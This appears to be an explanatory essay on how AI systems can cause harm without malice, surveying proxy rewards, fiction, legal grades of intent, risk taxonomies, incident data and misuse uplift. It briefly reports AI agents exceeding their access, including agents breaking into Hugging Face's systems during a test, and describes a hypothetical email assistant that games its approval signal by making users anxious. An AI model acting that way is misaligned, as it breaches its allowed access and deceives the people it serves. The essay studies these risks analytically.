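# How AI can cause harm without malice, and how dystopian and benign scenarios shape policy

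## Why the debate about AI moves between extremes

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do things people otherwise need their minds for, such as holding a conversation, writing software, recognising a face or planning a journey. The term dates from 1955, and for decades it was mainly specialists and novelists who took an interest in the subject. Now almost a billion people use general-purpose AI systems in their daily lives, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers.

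Public debate about AI tends to settle on one of two scenarios: either machines turn on people and win, or they end disease and drudgery. Both assume that the outcome depends on whether the machine, or whoever owns it, is good or wicked. Much research on AI risk starts instead with systems that do damage nobody intended. The central question is therefore what has to go wrong for AI to do serious harm, and whether anyone has to want it. The answer depends partly on how developers build these systems, which is very different from how they build other software.

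### Training, reward and agents

In an ordinary program, a programmer writes the rules. A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function made of connected nodes. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which set how strongly each node affects the next. Developers find these weights through training rather than choosing them by hand. The model produces an output, and an algorithm measures how far the output missed the target, then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples.

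AI models gain most of their raw knowledge in the first stage of training, called pre-training. A language model usually does this by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text from across the internet. The process takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it makes a poor assistant because a plausible continuation of a question may well be another question.

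Developers then refine the base model in post-training, using rewards. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, receives a grade (the reward), and the algorithm changes the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grade can come from people who compare answers and mark the better one, or from an automatic check. An automatic check works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can compare a result with the known answer or test the code.

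In AI training, a "reward" is a number used only to determine which way the training algorithm moves the model's weights; the model does not receive anything. That number can reflect only what somebody managed to measure. For example, a developer wants code that works and goes on working, but the score records that the code passed the tests. Researchers call such a score a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in that people use to train or judge a system in place of what they actually want from it. The two usually agree well enough, but when they differ, training follows the score because the algorithm has no other measure to use.

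Developers also cannot simply inspect a model after training to check what it has learned. They can read all of its billions of weights, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the inner workings of models as still poorly understood. In practice, developers test a model and watch what it does, but results on tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave in real use.

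Unlike a chatbot, which only answers, an AI agent can take actions. To make an agent, developers surround a model with software that gives it tools, such as a memory, a web browser or the ability to run code. The user states a goal in ordinary language. The model proposes a step, the software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next proposal. An agent repairing a broken program might read the files, change a line, run the tests, read the error message and try something else, dozens of times, with no person involved between the request and the result. An agent's mistake may therefore take effect before anyone has seen it, whereas a chatbot's wrong sentence does harm only if someone believes it and acts on it.

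None of these mechanisms involves hostility, but most people first encountered intelligent machines in stories, where hostility plays a very large part.

### Rebels and servants

People told stories about thinking machines long before they could build them. In Homer's *Iliad*, from roughly the eighth century BCE, the smith-god Hephaestus has golden attendants who can think and speak, and who serve him faithfully. In legend he also made Talos, a bronze giant that likewise did as intended, patrolling the shores of Crete and throwing stones at pirates.

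The story of a creation turning on its creator owes most to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), though its creature is flesh. The English writer Samuel Butler applied the fear to machines in an 1863 article, which asked whether they might evolve until they replaced humans as the dominant species. He developed the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), set in a country whose people have destroyed their machines as a precaution. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", ends with the robots wiping out their masters. Isaac Asimov, who wrote friendlier robot stories, called this recurring fear the "Frankenstein complex".

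The most famous fictional case of harmful AI is probably HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which speaks calmly and courteously while killing nearly all of its crew. HAL regularly appears on lists of great film villains, but the film leaves its motive unclear, and Arthur C. Clarke's novel does not attribute the killings to hatred. In the novel, the fault lies with the people who gave HAL the general task of relaying information accurately but ordered it, for this mission, to hide the voyage's true purpose from the two astronauts who were awake. HAL could not do both, and killing the crew would remove the need to deceive anyone.

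Fiction also has a tradition of helpful machines, such as Robby the Robot in *Forbidden Planet*, R2-D2 in *Star Wars*, the android Data in *Star Trek*, and WALL-E. Iain M. Banks developed the idea most fully in his Culture novels, where benevolent artificial Minds run a society that has abolished scarcity. The balance between the two traditions varies by country. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the hyper-aggressive Terminator of Western film with Japanese fiction, where intelligent machines appear more often as friends or tools, like the robot cat Doraemon.

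Some stories fit neither tradition. In Jack Williamson's novel *The Humanoids* (1948), robots become tyrants by following their directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". Since almost anything a person does carries some danger, the robots supervise every part of human life, and they lobotomise people who object in order to make them happy.

### Why the extremes dominate

The Royal Society, the United Kingdom's academy of sciences, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge examined these stories in four workshops between May 2017 and May 2018, with more than 150 participants from AI research, literature, history, journalism, politics and business. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which sets out the conclusions, found that the prevalent stories in the English-speaking West tend to feature machines with bodies,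 usually human ones. The stories also tend towards utopian or dystopian extremes, and they are by and about a narrow range of people.

The participants had fairly mundane explanations for this. Film and television need something to show, and an actor in a robot costume is easier to follow than a program on a server. Conflict makes for good stories, so dystopias are easier to write well than utopias. Studios approve films that resemble earlier successes, which helps explain how the *Terminator* series, begun in 1984, could be heading for a sixth instalment. Newspapers under time pressure use stock pictures, and in Britain the stock picture for AI safety was the Terminator.

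The hopes and fears about AI are also closely related. Machines that free people from work may also make them obsolete, and a machine that is perfect company may estrange people from one another. Who has control often determines whether a scenario is hopeful or dark. Control, or the loss of it, is a recurring motif in films about AI, according to an analysis of a database of more than 100,000 film subtitles that a speaker presented at the first workshop.

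This is weaker evidence than a systematic review because it is the considered opinion of a well-chosen group, mostly about Britain, and the Royal Society doesn't claim it is more than that. Part of it is also dated. In 2018 the participants could fairly complain that popular narratives dwelt on technology "decades if not centuries away", but people now routinely have fluent conversations with computers, which was one of HAL's abilities. The point about bodies has held up better. In December 2025, when the evidence for the 2026 international report closed, most experts still thought AI could not do household work with robots. The systems that worry researchers today are mostly software acting on other software, which is very hard to show in a film.

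Debate about other technologies has swung in similar ways. One workshop discussed nuclear power, which the public first associated with the mushroom cloud. Soon after, in 1954, Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the American atomic energy agency, promised electricity "too cheap to meter", a promise critics were still quoting decades later as an example of hype. Several participants thought fear of nuclear technology had done some good by pushing people in the industry to build safety into their habits early. An exaggerated story may therefore have useful effects, so its accuracy and its consequences should be judged separately.

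### Wiener's warning

One account of dangerous machines involves neither a rebel nor a tyrant, and it predates HAL. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) set out to correct the belief, which he met everywhere, that machines can produce only what their makers put into them and so must always remain under their makers' control.

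Wiener's counterexample was a program for playing checkers. It rated each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, each with its own weight. From time to time it stopped playing and used the record of past games to work out which weights would have fitted the wins best. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. The method clearly resembles modern training, and Wiener concluded that it deprives designers of a working understanding of how the machine reaches its conclusions, a problem that still troubles developers.

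Speed makes this worse, because people control a machine by watching it and stepping in, and a machine that acts faster than they can follow may finish before they know that anything is wrong. Wiener took his examples largely from folklore, in which magic carries out requests literally. The sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot stop it. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. In one of Wiener's own examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner by making unsaleable bottles. In another, a machine trained on war games to direct a nuclear war might win on points even though the country did not survive, if the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted. He concluded that when people cannot effectively interfere with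 a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they give it is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener's argument depends on someone describing the purpose incompletely and on correction coming too late. The bottle factory is not a very frightening example because the owner would presumably look into the warehouse at some point in those six months. If people can see the bottles piling up and reach the switch, they lose only some money and an afternoon to a badly stated purpose. The war machine is the better example because it meets both conditions.

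Wiener also still thought that machines might rebel. Elsewhere in the article he compared intelligent machines to slaves cleverer than their owners, held that complete obedience and complete intelligence do not go together, and thought that Butler's catastrophe was drawing nearer as machines improved. His argument about purposes does not depend on any of this, because it applies even to a machine with no ambition.

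### Scenarios, forecasts and warnings

Much confusion in the present debate comes from treating different kinds of statements about the future as if they were the same. Wiener was careful to distinguish them. He reported his friends' estimate that a machine would play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, but he gave no estimate of his own because he was not a chess expert. He gave no date for his claim about purposes.

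A forecast is an estimate of how likely something is, usually by a certain date, and it can turn out to be wrong. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in 1985 they could not.

A scenario describes one way events might unfold, without claiming that they will. In a dystopian scenario, AI leads to catastrophe, oppression or the loss of human control; in a benign one, it does no grave harm or greatly improves human life. People write scenarios to see whether each step plausibly follows from the last and what people could do at each one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains forecasts of AI capabilities made with the Forecasting Research Institute, as well as four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. These scenarios range from stagnation to accelerating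 progress. At most one of them can come true, but that doesn't make the others flawed.

A warning is a conditional claim that if people act in a certain way, in certain circumstances, they should expect a certain harm. If people listen and the harm never arrives, the warning may still have been sound. This also makes warnings hard to refute, and anyone who issues one should state its conditions clearly, as Wiener did, so that others can check whether they hold.

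The most common mistake is to read a scenario as a forecast. Detail makes a scenario more convincing but less probable. If a scenario has ten steps, each 90% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the whole scenario is only about 35%. A reader who finds every step believable will easily put it much higher. The opposite mistake, which is just as tempting, is to decide that there was never any danger because one step failed to happen, when many other routes might lead to the same outcome. Both mistakes apply equally to benign and dystopian scenarios.

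The question of how AI could cause harm, and whether anyone would have to intend it, was largely hypothetical in 1960, but by late 2026 it has become practical. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agents as rapidly becoming more powerful and more common, amid mounting incidents. Agents now work for hours with little supervision, and some have accessed outside systems without permission. OpenAI reported that during a test in July, a group of its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

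## Malice, negligence and accident: sorting harms by their cause

A company whose agents break into another company's systems during a test can truthfully say that it did not want that to happen. So can a driver who crashed while reading his phone, and a driver who crashed because a tyre in good condition burst on an empty road. People judge the two drivers very differently, and criminal lawyers have terms for the distinction. Those terms are useful for AI too, even in cases that never reach a court, because they separate several kinds of unintended harm.

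### Grades of fault

Courts grade many offences by the wrongdoer's state of mind. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, collected these grades from English and American law to see whether they could apply to software. Suppose a company sells a program that tells people whether to see a doctor about their symptoms, and someone dies after following its advice.

The most serious grade is direct intent, which the company has if it was aiming at the death. The Model Penal Code, a model statute that many American states have adapted, uses the phrase "conscious object". A result is also intended if it is only a means to something else. In 1960 an English court held that a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt an official. Intent doesn't depend on the odds of success either, so an assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably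 miss, but hits, has intended the killing.

Direct intent is broader than malice, if malice means wanting harm for its own sake. For example, a hired killer who has nothing against the victim has direct intent but no malice.

The next grade is the known side effect, which lawyers call oblique intent. Ashton's example is a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He doesn't want the passengers to die, but he knows that they almost certainly will if the bomb goes off. English juries may find intent in such a case only if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant realised it. That intent can be enough for murder. An exception covers people who act to prevent the harm they risk, such as a father who throws his child from a burning house knowing that the fall will cause grave injury. Without this grade, a wrongdoer could describe almost any outcome as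 an unintended side effect, and *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) raises the same worry about formal definitions of intent for software.

A reckless person knows of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and goes ahead anyway. The company would be reckless if it sold the program after its own doctors had warned that the program missed heart attacks. A negligent person should have noticed such a risk but didn't, as when the company never tested the program on heart attacks. Negligence mostly leads to claims for damages, while a criminal charge often requires at least recklessness.

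If the company took every reasonable precaution and nobody could have foreseen the cause of the death, it was a pure accident. Under some laws the company might still have to pay, because strict liability requires proof of the harm but not of anyone's state of mind.

Software makes these distinctions harder to draw because a program runs so many times. Ashton notes that repetition can turn a tiny chance of a bad outcome into a large one. If the symptom program gives fatal advice once in 200,000 uses, a company that expects a hundred million uses should expect about 500 deaths. It is not obvious whether to call that a risk or a practically certain side effect. Carmakers similarly know that some of their cars will kill people, and nobody charges them with murder. In practice, the judgment seems to depend on whether the risk was reasonable given the benefits and the precautions available. Courts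 ask that question about recklessness, and it has no clean numerical answer, since a 0.5% chance of killing someone is clearly different from the same chance of breaking a window.

### Whose intent

Each of these grades describes one party's state of mind, but a harm involving AI has at least three parties whose state of mind could matter: the developer, the user and the system itself.

A person who uses a program to commit a crime is as guilty as one who uses a crowbar. Responsibility is harder to assign in what some legal scholars call a hard AI crime, in which a system has learned, without instructions from anyone, to do something that would be criminal if a person did it with the necessary state of mind. The owner may have been negligent, but the more serious crimes require more than negligence, so it is possible that nobody is criminally responsible. The rules about accomplices don't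 solve this problem, because an accomplice's guilt depends on somebody else having committed the crime, and a program cannot legally commit one.

A court in Singapore faced a civil version of the problem in 2020. B2C2, a trading firm, used a program to buy and sell cryptocurrency on an exchange that Quoine ran. B2C2's programmer had given the program an extreme price to quote when it had no market data. Nine months later, an error in Quoine's software cut off the data, and the program traded at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, arguing that the contracts rested on a mistake B2C2 knew about. Because a program had made the trades, the judges asked what its programmer had known when he wrote it. They weren't convinced he knew that other traders would accept the price only by mistake, and they rejected Quoine's argument.

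That solution works for a program that always gives the same output for the same input, because its behaviour can be traced to somebody's decision, but it works much less well for a system that learned its behaviour in training. Ashton therefore proposes definitions of intent that could apply to the system directly, assuming that intent does not require a human brain. He also expects software to be easier to judge than people in one respect. An English judge once told a jury that nobody can take the top off a man's head and look at his intentions, but investigators can inspect a program to see which outcomes it predicted.

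This now looks optimistic, because developers can tell little from a trained network's weights. Ashton himself pointed out that some learning systems, including ones that play games better than any person, choose actions without explicitly predicting the results, so there may be no prediction to find.

The safest approach is to assess each party's intent and negligence separately. If a fraudster uses an ordinary chatbot to write letters to pensioners, the fraudster has direct intent, the developer may or may not have been negligent, and the chatbot need not have had any intention of its own.

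### Four classifications

By 2019, analysts commonly divided AI risks into misuse, where a person uses AI unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that this division looks only at the last step before the harm. They compared AI to the railways of 1914, which ran as intended and which nobody misused. According to a well-known interpretation that historians still dispute, the railways nevertheless helped to bring on the First World War, because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise completely and at once or not at all.

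Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe distinguish structural risks from misuse and accidents by asking whether a change in one person's behaviour would have made the harm much less likely. For misuse or an accident, it usually would, and that person might be a criminal or a careless engineer. A risk is structural if changing any one party's behaviour would leave it about the same, because its causes lie in the incentives and circumstances that all the parties share. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set it off.

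In *TASRA*, a taxonomy of risks to whole societies, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2023) of the University of California, Berkeley, sort risks by accountability, using yes-or-no questions about the people who created the technology. The first question is whether a unified group, such as a company, was behind it. If not, the type is "diffusion of responsibility". Their example is the flash crash of 2010, when trading programs from many firms interacted and wiped over a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. If there was such a group, the next questions are whether it expected a major effect on society, whether it expected a substantial risk, whether it intended harm and, if so, whether it was acting for a state.

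The answers produce five further types: "bigger than expected", "worse than expected", "willful indifference", criminal weaponisation and state weaponisation. In one of the paper's stories, an email assistant learns from which of its drafts people choose to send. Users send more drafts when the accompanying explanation makes them nervous about offending somebody, so the assistant gradually makes a large part of the population anxious and distrustful. The company did not want this to happen, so the case is "worse than expected". In another story, employees warn that a company's automated testing is finding ways to grow by creating problems for its own users, but it never seems a convenient time to change a profitable strategy. This is "willful indifference", which does not fit naturally into a division between misuse and accident but corresponds fairly closely to the known side effect and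 to recklessness in law.

Because every question has only two answers, every harm to society falls into some category. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such complete coverage is easy to achieve, since one could also sort all risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number. They plainly mean to include deliberate misuse, but their questions concern the creators' intentions, so a criminal's abuse of someone else's well-meant product does not fit easily.

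*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, means to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as systems that match highly skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. It sorts risks into four groups according to the precautions they call for. In misuse, a user deliberately causes harm against the developer's wishes, so the developer should restrict access to dangerous abilities. In misalignment, the system "knowingly" causes harm that the developer did not intend, so the developer should train it better and also guard against it as a security team guards against an untrustworthy employee. In a mistake, the system does not know that harm will follow, and ordinary safety engineering can address much of the risk. Structural risks arise from the interactions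 of many people, organisations or systems, and mostly require new norms and institutions.

Only this one of the four schemes separates misalignment from mistakes by what the system knows, and Shah and colleagues use "know" in a very broad sense. A system counts as knowing the reason for a harmful output if it could in principle predict that reason, which must therefore be present somewhere in the system or its training. If a model rejects loan applications from a minority group more often because some part of it responds to the applicants' group, the harm counts as misalignment, even if the model could never put the reason into words. A chatbot that jokes about death to someone who, unknown to it, is at a funeral has made a mistake, because the reason the joke does harm lies outside the system.

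The definition has a sensible purpose, since an inspector with perfect tools could find the loan model's bias by examining the model but could not learn about the funeral that way. But it makes "knowingly" much weaker than it is in criminal law, where a person must be aware of what will happen. Shah and colleagues say that the human equivalent of their category would include unconscious bias. Their summary of misalignment as a case where the AI is "an adversary" therefore suggests more hostility than the definition requires, because a loan model can be misaligned in their sense without anything resembling ill will.

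The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions range from invented facts and faulty code to a future loss of control over AI systems, so the category roughly matches the older term "accident". Systemic risks come from the widespread use of capable AI across society and the economy, and include effects on jobs and on people's ability to think for themselves. They overlap with structural risks but are defined by how widely people use the technology, not by whether a change in one party's behaviour would help. European law uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

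The four schemes line up roughly as follows.

| What happens | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Critch and Russell | Shah and colleagues | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone uses AI to do harm on purpose | Misuse | Criminal or state weaponisation | Misuse, if the developer did not want the harm | Malicious use |
| Developers foresee harm and go ahead for profit | Accident or structure | Wilful indifference | No area of its own | No category of its own |
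| A system errs through lack of ability or information | Accident | Bigger or worse than expected | Mistake | Malfunction |
| A system pursues something its developers did not intend | Accident | Usually worse than expected | Misalignment | Malfunction |
| Many parties' choices combine, and no single change would prevent the harm | Structure | Diffusion of responsibility | Structural risk | Partly systemic risk |

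The match is loose, and it is weakest in the second row, where three of the four schemes have no settled place for a developer who foresees harm and carries on. The DeepMind scheme also has a gap that mirrors the one in TASRA. If misuse means acting against the developer's intent, a government that builds its own system for persecuting people is not misusing it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their four areas overlap and omit some harms, and that many real cases will be mixtures, as when a human criminal helps a misaligned system.

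Sorting harms by cause matters in practice because a remedy for one cause can make another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for making AI systems follow human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that faithfully does what its operator wants will also do what a bad operator wants. They don't think the conflict is unavoidable, and they recommend good governance and methods of controlling AI systems that do not depend on the systems' goals. Someone who treats all AI danger as a single problem is unlikely to notice the conflict.

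### The Uber crash of 2018

In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the crash to show that the last step before a harm rarely explains it fully. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the crash a purely technical failure. By their account, later investigations found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision, but engineers had deliberately switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit.

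Nobody wanted a death, which rules out malice and direct intent. Oblique intent would require that someone thought a death practically certain, and nothing in the account suggests that. But this was hardly a pure accident. The engineers were reckless if they understood that they were creating a serious and unjustifiable danger, and negligent if they did not understand it but should have. Which applies depends on what they knew at the time, and that cannot be determined from a description of the pressures on them.

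The structural test classifies its own example less neatly than one might expect. If the engineers had left the brake on, the car would apparently have stopped. That one decision made the difference, so by the strict wording of the test this was an accident. But if a more cautious engineer had refused to switch the brake off, the competitors and the worried chief executive would still have been there, and somebody else might well have made the same trade-off. Incentives made the choice tempting, and the choice led to the person's death. The facts as told suggest that neither explanation rules out the other.

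The other schemes also fit the crash poorly. TASRA applies only to harm on the scale of a society, although its nearest equivalent would be an indifferent company. In DeepMind's terms the crash looks most like a mistake, except that the car did not lack information. It had detected the person, but the developers had removed its means of acting on that. "Malfunction" is not quite right for a brake that stayed off because people had switched it off. A system can do exactly what its engineers set it to do and still be dangerous. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the previous year's edition of the international report, argues more generally that reliability is related to safety but is not the same thing.

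### The dispute over "accident"

The AI researcher David Krueger objects to calling such events accidents at all. His post on the discussion site LessWrong, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023), is about existential risk ("x-risk"), roughly the risk of human extinction. He argued that "accident" suggests something nobody could have predicted, and so excuses developers who should have known better and in some cases surely did. He also objected to "misuse", because it suggests a villain who set out to destroy the world, which almost nobody wants to do. Krueger instead expects the harm to come from people who are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. He considers most of the risk structural, like climate change.

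Rohin Shah, who later led the DeepMind paper, replied under Krueger's post that people often use "accident" for harms they blame on someone. They call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, for example, and blame Boeing for them. To Shah, "structural" sounded like an excuse, since it implies that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. He agreed that "accident" can suggest blamelessness in contexts other than the release of a technology or product.

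Krueger called this a good point, but worried that people would then think developers need only be more careful, and overlook the incentives to be less careful. Other readers disagreed about what "accident" ordinarily means. One noted that in aviation it means an unplanned and undesired loss, while another reported that road-safety specialists are abandoning the word because it sounds like an excuse. Both are probably right about their own fields, so a mixed audience can't tell from the word alone whether anyone was at fault.

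The physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised a more substantial difficulty. He wanted a way to distinguish an AI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on from one that does so because they wanted it to. In his experience, newcomers assume that any talk of AI catastrophe means a deliberate one, even after many corrections. Krueger answered that a known side effect is not an accident. Byrnes eventually agreed that some catastrophes are neither accident nor misuse. If two countries fight a war with advanced AI and humanity dies in the crossfire, the systems may have done what their operators asked even though neither country wanted that result.

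Much of the disagreement comes from using one word to settle both whether anyone wanted the harm and whether anyone was at fault. "Accident" says only that nobody wanted it. The word is still useful for harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways, provided the speaker also says how careless people were. Rob Bensinger, another participant, pointed out that if "recklessness" simply replaced it, researchers who don't feel reckless at work might conclude that the warning is about somebody else.

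### Counting harms by intent

It would be useful to know how much harm from AI is deliberate. Two collections give figures that look like an answer.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and collaborators, collects risks described in other sources. The March 2025 version contains 1,612 risks from 65 classifications. Slattery and colleagues coded 34% of the risks as intentional and 35% as unintentional. For the remaining 31%, the original source did not clearly specify intent, which is a large share given how much the remedy depends on it.

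These percentages are shares of the risks that authors chose to list, whether or not those risks have ever occurred, and a minor nuisance counts as much as a catastrophe. Slattery and colleagues count a risk as intentional if it is an "expected outcome from pursuing a goal". That definition includes known side effects as well as directly intended harms, so the 34% does not measure malice. Competition between developers, a common structural explanation, accounts for only about 1% of the listed risks, although 21% of the documents discuss it. An author may discuss competition for a whole chapter but list it as a single risk.

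The second collection, the AI Incident Database, gathers reports of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. On 26 July 2026, its page of MIT classifications listed 560 incidents as unintentional (about 57%), 416 as intentional (42%) and 12 as other (1%). The largest specific groups were failures of ability or robustness (253 incidents) and fraud, scams and targeted manipulation (193).

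Software assigned these labels automatically, and "intentional" does not reliably mean that the record names a human as the main cause. The same page lists a human as the main cause of only 281 incidents, so at least 135 of the 416 intentional incidents must have a different main cause, nearly always the AI. Perhaps the software sometimes attributes a deepfake to the program that produced it and sometimes to the person who ordered it.

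MIT also runs a tracker that classifies the database's incidents with a language model. It shows that the share of intentional incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share caused mainly by humans. The share involving fraud and manipulation has grown, while the share due to lack of ability has fallen. Systems that generate images, video or voices now account for about half of all reported incidents. The tracker's developers say that their model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but they had not yet published the study behind this claim. They advise readers to treat the trends as indicative and to check them by other means.

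The main problem is how incidents enter the database, and better labels would not remove it. Somebody has to notice a harm, connect it with AI and make it public, usually through the press, and then somebody has to submit it. Deliberate and accidental harms are not equally likely to get through these steps. A faked video of a politician is likely to attract news coverage, whereas a person who is refused a loan because of a faulty model may never learn that a model was involved.

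Uneven press coverage can greatly distort the mix of causes in an incident database. If a year had 1,000 deliberate harms and 10,000 accidental ones, and the press reported one in ten of the deliberate harms but only one in 200 of the accidental ones, the database would receive 100 deliberate cases and 50 accidental ones. Two-thirds of its incidents would be deliberate, compared with about 9% of all harms that year. Nobody knows the real reporting rates, which may favour accidental harm in some fields, so nobody can correct for them.

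A rising share is hard to interpret for the same reason. Criminals may be using AI more, which is quite plausible given how cheap convincing fakes have become. But the share would also rise if journalists lost interest in chatbot errors, or if systems made fewer errors while fraud stayed equally common. Even a complete list of harms would give only a count. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how often people used the systems, just as air safety statisticians know how many flights took off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that harms from AI-generated content in crime are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

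Incident reports undercount structural harm the most. Each report needs a specific date, victim and system, and a gradual loss of jobs or trust may have none of these.

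## Misuse: when a person intends the harm

Misuse is easier to recognise than gradual harm because somebody chose a victim and a method, and even people who doubt that machines will turn against anyone accept it as a danger. It therefore gives a baseline for judging harms that nobody intends. In a Breakthrough Journal essay, writers who describe themselves as sceptical of talk about AI doom argue that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. They think worry about disobedient machines has diverted attention from what people might do with obedient ones.

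Malice in the strict sense is uncommon even here, since a fraudster wants a pensioner's savings and has no use for the pensioner's misery.

### Rules, purposes and power

The simplest misuse breaks rules that any AI developer would set. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company, which makes the Claude models, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and posted it on a public website to press the victim for a ransom.

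A person can also use a permitted function to cause harm. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, use the example of phishing, in which a criminal's email lures the reader into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The danger is in the linked page, which the model that wrote the email has no access to.

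The hardest cases involve a powerful institution that acts lawfully, or at least without fear of its own courts, in ways that others call abuse. According to Anthropic's 2026 report, a consultant for Mali's security authorities used Claude to design a system for intercepting communications on all the country's mobile networks. In China, a unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups has gone from many teams of analysts to a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Anthropic's rules forbid building dossiers on dissidents, so the company treats such work as misuse, though the officials would presumably call it public security. Calling state surveillance "misuse" is a judgement about the legitimate use of power that no technical test can settle.

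### Uplift

A criminal who uses AI might have been able to commit the same crime without it. Uplift is the chance that someone succeeds with AI minus the chance that the same person would succeed without it, using whatever other means are available. If a forger would succeed 30% of the time with only a search engine and 50% of the time with both a search engine and a chatbot, the uplift is 20 percentage points. A chatbot that correctly answers a dangerous question may provide no uplift if a web search gives the same answer.

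The right measure of the danger AI adds is the difference between a person's chance of causing the harm with AI and without it. Multiplying that difference by the number of attempts and the harm done by each success gives the expected extra harm. A ratio is less informative, since doubling a 30% chance raises it far more than doubling a chance of one in a million. A test of what a model knows is an even less direct measure of the added danger.

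The result depends on what the model is compared with. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend assessing "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to that from existing models and other technology. Under a method they helped to develop, openly released models added little risk in the automated detection of software flaws but substantial risk in the creation of sexual images without consent. However, if developers compare each new model only with the previous one, they can overlook a large total increase in risk that builds up in small steps. Uplift per attempt also leaves out people who would never have tried without AI, so their attempts need to be counted separately.

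### A trial in a real laboratory

The most direct evidence on biology comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial randomly gave 76 participants access to the internet alone and 77 access to both the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

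Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The measured uplift was slightly negative, but the difference was well within what chance would produce.

The participants with AI did get further. More of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, and 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others. Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues also ran a post hoc analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect and even some harm to performance.

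The trial is better evidence against a very large effect in 2025 than against a modest one, and it doesn't prove that AI gives novices no help. When planning it, the researchers expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Over the weeks, participants with AI came to think that it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Much laboratory skill is manual, and video may teach it better than text does.

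The trial was easier than reality in some ways, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one project. It also provides little evidence about skilled users or later models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case. Still, it addresses the real question much more directly than most earlier work did. For example, the one developer trial listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan on paper.

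### What developers say about newer models

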